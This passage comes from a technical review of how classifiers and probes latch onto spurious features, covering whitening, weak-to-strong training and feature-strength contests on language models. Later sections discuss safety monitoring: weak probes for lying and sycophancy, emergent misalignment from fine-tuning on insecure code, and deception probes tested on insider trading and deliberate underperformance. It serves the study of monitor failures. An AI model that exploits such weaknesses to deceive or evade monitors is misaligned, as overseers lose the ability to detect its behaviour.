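| Corrected weight, 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

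The paper describes the corrected weight as strongly better in this example, but the equations show that nearly all of the gain comes from using a weight at all. The correction mainly makes the two errors equal. Discarding data does much worse than reweighting here because it leaves only two examples per feature. It outperformed reweighting on the separable data discussed earlier, so which method is better depends on whether the head can fit the held-out data perfectly.

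The correction exists only if δ is below 2π, so the minority must have more than half as many examples as there are features. With fewer examples, the minority has a higher error than the majority at every finite weight. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, so the condition, taken literally, would require more than 1,024 minority examples.

In practice, far fewer features seem to matter. *Thumb on the Scale* reports that three directions captured 99% of the variance in the representation of a network fine-tuned to recognise straight hair in CelebA, and two were enough for a network that separated aeroplanes from trucks. With these as the effective number of features and 20 held-out examples, the formula raises the minority weight from 3.8 to 5.3 for hair and from 10 to about 21 for aeroplanes. The larger weights lowered the worst-class error in both tasks, but the results were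 noisy because the aeroplane sample contained only one or two minority images.

These experiments balance classes rather than groups defined by a spurious feature. The same loss can weight groups, but the Gaussian model has no spurious feature, so it does not show how the best weight depends on p.

### Why large variance makes a feature cheap

Holstege and colleagues change the coordinates in which the head fits the examples, rather than changing which examples it has to fit, as balancing does. They do this because the length of a max-margin classifier's weight vector depends on how widely each feature varies.

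Consider the directions along which the representation varies independently, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. Let λ_k be the variance along direction k and w_k the classifier's weight on it. The contribution of that direction to the output then has standard deviation v_k = w_k·√λ_k. Rewriting the squared length in terms of these contributions gives

‖w‖² = Σ w_k² = Σ v_k²/λ_k.

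A contribution of a given size therefore needs a smaller weight in a direction of large variance. If the background has variance 25 and the bird has variance 1, a contribution with standard deviation 1 adds 0.04 to the squared length of the weight vector when it comes from the background and 1 when it comes from the bird. The max-margin classifier can therefore rely more on the background even if the bird separates the classes better. An ordinary penalty on squared weights also favours directions of large variance, so the argument applies to regularised probes that never approach the max-margin limit.

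*Whitening* removes the preference by centring the data, rotating them onto the independent directions, and dividing each direction by its standard deviation, so that every λ_k becomes 1. *Standardisation*, which is more common, only rescales each original coordinate. If 100 coordinates all encode the background and move together, standardisation gives each of them variance 1, but their shared direction still has variance 100.

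Whitening can also be understood in terms of margins. For centred data, the squared length of the whitened weight vector is proportional to the average squared margin in the original data. The classifier must still give every example a margin of at least 1, but minimising this length now penalises larger margins. This links whitening to the losses designed by Puli and colleagues, which discourage unequal margins.

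Holstege and colleagues analysed artificial data like those of Puli and colleagues, in which the core and spurious features have noise of relative size σ and there are more noise inputs than examples. As the dataset grows, the ratio of spurious to core contribution after whitening tends to

(2p − 1)σ² / (1 + σ² − (2p − 1)²).

The size of the spurious feature does not appear in this formula. For p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.02 when σ = 0.1 and 0.59 when σ = 1. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of a large spurious feature, but the classifier still relies on that feature when noise in the core feature leaves some doubt about the label.

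Whitening also does not remove every geometric skew. In the earlier example, where a half-hidden animal appears only on majority ground, minimising the average squared margin gives the same two weights as the max-margin classifier, so whitening would change nothing. This follows from the equations and is not a published result, but Holstege and colleagues also state that whitening does not address the other causes that Nagarajan and colleagues identified.

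### What whitening does on real representations

For their main tests, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the image benchmarks and BERT on MultiNLI, then fitted a regularised logistic probe to each representation. They used no group labels to fit the probe or choose its penalty. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which means that standardisation lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also improved results significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

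As the derivation predicts, the probes' weights lined up with the directions of largest variance without preprocessing, and with directions of much smaller variance after whitening. The same shift occurred on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy barely changed there. Reducing a probe's preference for high-variance directions therefore helps only if the spurious feature lies along them. Negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not lie along those directions, and a classifier may need them anyway.

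Whitening helped less when combined with methods that already rebalance the data. It improved worst-group accuracy for deep feature reweighting and AFR on Waterbirds, which suggests that the models still relied somewhat on the background after balanced refitting. Most differences on the other datasets were not statistically significant, and with one method whitening lowered the result on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

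Whitening magnifies noise when the number of features is close to the number of examples, because some directions then have almost no measured variance and are divided by a tiny standard deviation. On the artificial data, plain whitening performed poorly in this case. Holstege and colleagues avoid the problem with an estimator that adjusts each variance before the division. On the real benchmarks, the choice of estimator made no significant difference.

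### Whether better pretraining reduces reliance

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues described earlier showed that pretrained networks rely less on a spurious feature than networks trained from random weights. It is harder to tell whether better pretraining reduces this reliance further, because newer models usually differ from older ones in architecture, data and training method all at once.

Holstege and colleagues repeated their tests with two newer models: a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, and DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT. Whitening had broadly similar effects, although on CelebA standardisation now worked about as well. On MultiNLI, DeBERTa-v3 had much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT before any whitening. The better pretrained model therefore produced a gain that whitening could not, but the comparison does not show which of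 the model's improvements was responsible.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study whether *weak-to-strong* training passes a weak model's reliance on a spurious feature to a stronger one. In this kind of training, developers fine-tune a weak pretrained model (the teacher) on a small labelled dataset and use it to label a larger one. They then fine-tune a stronger pretrained model (the student) on the teacher's labels.

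Their theory treats the student's advantage as an assumption. Both models represent the core feature fully, but the teacher's representation mixes it with more information about which group an example belongs to. Let η_L be the minority share in the teacher's labelled data and η_U the minority share in the data that the teacher labels for the student. Suppose that the test data are balanced, that the student has unlimited data, and that the two models represent groups in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, their errors are then

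teacher: P + (½ − η_L)²·M

student: 1 + (η_U − η_L)²·M.

Here P is one plus the number of group features in the teacher's representation, and M measures how far apart the groups lie in that representation. If both datasets have the same minority share, the last term of the student's error is zero and the student always has lower error than its teacher. If η_L is 0.4 and η_U is 0.1, the teacher's error is P + 0.01M and the student's is 1 + 0.09M. The student is then worse whenever M exceeds 12.5(P − 1), regardless of how much teacher-labelled data it is trained on.

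This happens because the teacher's mistakes depend on the group. The part of these mistakes that the student could confuse with the core signal averages out only over the mix of groups in the teacher's training data. If the student trains on a different mix, it learns the remainder as if it were part of the core feature.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five pretrained image models, freezing each representation and training only the head. The models included a ResNet-18, a DINOv2 transformer and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The four datasets, including Waterbirds, had either a spurious background or a spurious link between age and gender. A more balanced unlabelled set helped the student when the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the teacher had learned from data with the original correlation, students were on average more accurate than their teachers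 if the unlabelled set kept the original minority share, but this advantage shrank as the set became more balanced. The teacher was the same throughout, so the students must have become less accurate.

The gains from balanced retraining therefore depend on correct labels for the minority examples as well as balanced inputs. A head trained on biased labels can still learn the bias, even when the representation is strong.

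Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% of its previous value on Waterbirds, 8% on a dataset of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes, and 4% on the dataset of faces. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced, part of the benefit came from discarding minority examples, which brought the mix of groups closer to that in the teacher's training data.

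Which of two models counted as the stronger could change between datasets, so these results do not rank pretraining methods. Liu and colleagues also chose datasets fairly close to the models' pretraining data, because weak-to-strong training requires useful features in both representations. The models may lack such features for specialised images, such as medical scans.

### What benchmarks with labelled groups can show

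Group labels let researchers measure worst-group accuracy and change a dataset's group balance while holding its size fixed. The conclusion that group balance explains the effect of last-layer retraining depends on both. But the smallest groups also have few test examples. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so one image changes the accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point. If the true accuracy is 85%, the measured accuracy would fall within about five points of it in 95% of random samples of that size. Repeating the training with different random seeds does not measure this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same 180 images.

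Baseline accuracy also varies between papers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after ordinary fine-tuning is 60% for Sagawa and colleagues, 63% for Chaudhuri and colleagues and 69% for Gourabathina and colleagues. This makes it hard to compare gains of a few points across papers.

A more basic limit is that a benchmark measures only the groups that someone has labelled. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that if a method minimises the worst error over known groups, there is always some group whose omission causes one of two problems. Either ordinary training already solves the problem without that group, which makes the method pointless, or one of the method's possible solutions does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The result does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

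In one experiment on CivilComments, labels were revealed for one identity at a time, such as comments that mention Muslims, and methods were scored by their worst accuracy over all identities. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 48%. Deep feature reweighting, which retrained the last layer on the revealed groups, scored between 64% and 67%, so balancing one identity also helped with others. AFR, which used the revealed labels only to choose its settings, scored about 38%, although its results varied by about 12 points between runs. MARLA, which used the labels in the same way as AFR, scored between 65% and 67%. Like any correction to the last layer, however, it cannot recover a feature that the representation lacks.

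## Tests on language models when two features always agree

Every method of balancing the groups needs at least a few minority examples. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, p is 1 and there are no minority examples. A classifier that uses only the animal and one that uses only the ground label the data equally well, so nothing in the data indicates which feature the developers intended. More photographs from the same source repeat the same two combinations, and longer training only makes the classifier more confident.

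### How the representation decides

With p = 1, the four points of the earlier task shrink to two: cows on grass at (1, B) and camels on sand at (−1, −B), where B is the size of the spurious feature. The only condition left for the max-margin classifier is a + bB ≥ 1, which gives

a = 1/(1 + B²), b = B/(1 + B²).

Each feature's weight is proportional to its scale, and its contribution is its weight times its scale, so the ground contributes B² times as much as the shape. For B = 2, the ground contributes 0.8 and the shape 0.2, so a cow on sand has a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and is misclassified. For B = 0.5, the contributions swap and the classifier labels that cow correctly. This is an extreme case of the preference for high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues described.

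When the two features always agree, gradient descent from zero relies on the spurious feature from the first step, because every gradient points along (1, B). For any p below 1, this reliance disappears in the limit. But at p = 0.999 and B = 1, the earlier formulas still give a ratio of 0.75 at t = 1,000, so in practice a nearly perfect correlation behaves much like a perfect one.

The same calculation works for a network's representation. Suppose that switching feature F from one value to the other moves the representation by a vector d_F, and switching feature G moves it by d_G. The two training classes then differ by d_F + d_G, which is also the direction of the max-margin classifier. On an example that combines F's first value with G's second, the output is proportional to

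(d_F + d_G)·(d_F − d_G) = ‖d_F‖² − ‖d_G‖².

The classifier therefore follows whichever feature moves the representation further. The formula also implies that one number per feature is enough to predict which of any two features the classifier will follow, and that it makes no difference which value of F goes with which value of G in training.

Older experiments support the idea that pretraining determines which of the two features a model uses. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on tasks where a grammatical feature and a surface feature fitted the labels equally well. The models represented both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but began to prefer the grammatical ones only after more than a billion words. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes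 a similar result from Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easily a probe extracts it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain for it. When two features always agree, the evidence for them is equal, so the prediction depends only on how easily each can be extracted.

### One strength per feature

A 2026 experiment ran such contests on a large scale with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one contest, every training example was either Spanish text with code or English text without code. The fine-tuned model then had to classify the two missing combinations, Spanish text without code and English text with code. It sorted them by language rather than by whether they contained code.

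The experiment covered 37 features, including language, formal tone, planted words, lying and sycophancy. These formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair can agree in two ways, giving 1,326 contests. A language model wrote the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and a second model checked that each passage had the intended features. The researcher compared full fine-tuning, in which the model learned to answer "X" or "Y" after each passage, with a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage.

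The outcome of a contest is the log-odds in favour of one feature, averaged over the two missing combinations. The researcher fitted a single strength for each feature so that differences in strength matched these outcomes as closely as possible, much as chess ratings summarise the results of games. To test the strengths, the researcher refitted them without one pair and predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

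Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits throughout a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the safety-related features, especially harmfulness, became stronger under fine-tuning but mostly remained weak. If a developer's examples of lying all share some feature of style, the resulting classifier is therefore likely to detect that style instead of lying.

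For probes, a feature's strength closely tracked the difference in mean activations, as the two-point calculation suggests. The ranking of features was nearly identical in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. Making the losing feature more blatant had little effect. For example, a classifier that had learned emotional tone still sorted passages by tone after they were rewritten so that every sentence was an absurd falsehood. Across all features that could vary in intensity, such changes altered the winner in one of 663 probe contests.

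AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct. The researcher worries most about the generated text, which was only spot-checked. An error there could affect both fine-tuning and probes, so their agreement on weak features would not rule it out.

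### Where fine-tuning departs from the calculation

Feature strengths under fine-tuning followed the activation differences much less closely. They had a rank correlation of 0.63 with differences averaged over the passage, but 0.85 with differences at the final position, just before the model answers. Planted words and random strings were far stronger under fine-tuning than the averaged differences would predict. This makes sense if fine-tuning teaches the model to detect them, since one word in a long passage barely changes an average but attention can carry information about it to the final position.

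Fine-tuning also sometimes contradicted the prediction that reversing the pairing doesn't change which feature the model learns. For example, the model learned mood when one class was happy and confident and the other was sad and hedged, but it learned confidence when happy was paired with hedged and sad with confident. Probes almost never switched features in this way. It is unsurprising that the two-point calculation describes probes better than fine-tuning, because it holds the representation fixed, as a probe does.

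Results were unstable when the two features had similar strength. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same answer to nearly every passage and used neither feature. Repeating a run on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

### Naming the intended feature

Developers who know which feature they want can name it in the prompt. In fine-tuning, this moved the classifier towards the named feature in most tests, including most of those where it had relied more on the other feature. On the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. Prompts can also help when a model learns from examples in its input without any training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), simple explanations steered which of several possible features the model used.

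Naming the feature in the prompt changed the model's answer but barely changed the probe results. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have influenced the activations of every later word, but the model's representation of the text hardly changed.

This seems to contradict *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), which found that describing the task improved probes on a version of GPT-4o, especially when there was little training data or the test data came from a different distribution. But those probes mostly read the activations at the last position, after a question such as whether the passage contains violence. Averaging over positions worked substantially worse, so the position of the probe may explain part of the difference.

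The comparison prompt probably explains more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added different instructions after the user's message and trained probes to detect malicious inputs. They tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on and measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious input above a random harmless one. The table gives the change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with no added text.

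| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, asking for a classification helped, but also naming the criterion barely improved the ranking. Naming it did improve detection when the probe was limited to flagging 1% of harmless inputs. The feature-strength experiment compared prompts that named a feature with neutral prompts of the same form, so it measured only the effect of the name. A small effect of naming on probes is consistent with David and Fomin's results.

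### Adding the missing combinations

If developers can write examples of a missing combination, they can break the correlation directly. In the two-point task, adding cows on sand is enough, even without camels on grass. The max-margin classifier must then satisfy the same conditions as it would with all four points, so it ignores the ground and also labels camels on grass correctly.

Language models only partly met this ideal. Adding one missing combination to the training data made the classifier rely more on the intended feature for nearly every pair of features, and it labelled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically once the spurious feature was stronger by about 12.7 units of log-odds. These failures occurred mostly when the intended feature was a safety behaviour such as lying.

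When the researcher added fewer counterexamples, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. This result fits geometric skew better than statistical skew, which depends on the share, but the experiment did not test the two explanations against each other.

### Finding shortcuts in existing text classifiers

Writing counterexamples requires knowing which feature is spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such features. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for negation words. The method keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. Finally, another language model removes the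 pattern while preserving the meaning, and the method measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

On MNLI, this procedure confirmed nine of ten selected patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Change in the label's probability after removal | Confirmed for |
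|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | −7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | −7.4 points | Neither |

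Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a classifier doesn't always use a strong correlation in the data. But the average effect in that row is nearly as large as the one for negation, and the pattern is rare, so the test may have had too few examples. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence, because the data were the same and RoBERTa's effects were small for the three patterns that only BERT used.

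The patterns can also replace human group labels. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with hand-labelled groups.

However, the method does not show which patterns are spurious. On CivilComments, the largest effect came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. When several patterns occurred together, the edits removed them all at once, so the measured effect of one pattern may include the effects of others. The method can also find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it cannot find lying or most other features that safety monitors are meant to detect.

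A perfect correlation also leaves no examples with a different label to check. The edits could still work because they create the missing combinations, but someone would have to decide which feature to remove.

### Whether spurious features are surprising

The two-point calculation explains which feature a model relies on by the feature's size in the representation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that spurious features produce large gradients because the pretrained model assigns them low probability. Its main example is a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every training example contains both the task, T, and the manner of a malicious programmer, S, so the two always agree.

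The argument splits the training loss into two parts:

−log P(T) − log P(S given T).

The pretrained model can already write some code, so learning the task produces moderate gradients. But it does not yet predict a malicious manner whenever it writes code, so the gradients for the manner are large at first. The manner is also the same in every example, so its gradients add up in one direction, while the task involves many different skills and its gradients spread over many directions.

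Gilligan-Lee and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. Let s be the average strength of the spurious gradient, m the size of the average task gradient and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. With enough data, the overlap between the largest direction of change and the spurious direction is at least

1 − 2m/(s√r).

If the spurious gradient is twice as strong as the task gradient and r is 25, the overlap is at least 0.8. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. More data removes sampling noise but does not improve either bound.

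The theorem suggests a remedy in which developers fine-tune once, find the largest direction of change in each weight matrix, and start again, removing that direction from every gradient. On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this reduced the share of misaligned answers from 59.1% to zero, or from 4.0% to zero excluding incoherent answers. The model still produced vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a test on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, the remedy cut the model's rightward drift on other topics by more than half.

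These results are good evidence that the unwanted behaviour lies largely along one direction, separate from the task. They are weaker evidence that surprise makes that direction large, because the theorem assumes that s is much larger than m and the experiments measure neither. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the same insecure code causes no broad misalignment when the examples present it as educational. The framing therefore matters, but the educational examples may teach a harmless manner just as strongly.

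The argument also does not carry over directly to classifiers. A model learning to write code must predict the malicious text itself, so its loss rises when the malice is unexpected. The fine-tuned classifiers in the feature-strength experiment predicted only a label from each passage, so an unusual passage did not by itself raise their loss. Lying can therefore be a weak feature for a classifier even if learning to lie would produce large gradients.

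### From constructed pairs to monitors in use

The evidence on probes matters in practice because developers use them to monitor language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work that put such probes into production at Google. Constructed pairs can test probes on the combinations of features missing from training. They can show that a probe for sycophancy has learned the user's tone instead, which an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data would hide.

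These tests cannot show how often real training data contain a perfect correlation, or how strong the features in those data are. Real text also contains many features at once. When the researcher extended the feature-strength experiment from two correlated features to six, probes and fine-tuning agreed less. "Lying" in that experiment meant passages with false statements, written by a model that was following instructions. A model that deceives its user on its own initiative may represent lying differently. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* similarly argues that a popular dataset of short biographies is too simple for judging methods that remove unwanted features.

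Existing monitoring data contain perfect correlations. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on a collection in which six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets excluded from training. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on datasets that mixed both classes, so perfect correlation is not the only cause. Reweighting examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap.

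A probe can fail on new data even when the representation contains the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play. Its AUC was 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those settings reached 0.94 and 0.87 using 100 directions taken from the role-play data, so those directions did contain the information.

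Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the new settings to choose about 15 of these directions. With those directions, a probe trained only on role-play reached an AUC of 0.93 for insider trading and 0.83 for underperformance. They also had a language model choose directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without any data from the new settings. This also raised the AUC, to 0.88 for insider trading but only to 0.66 for underperformance.
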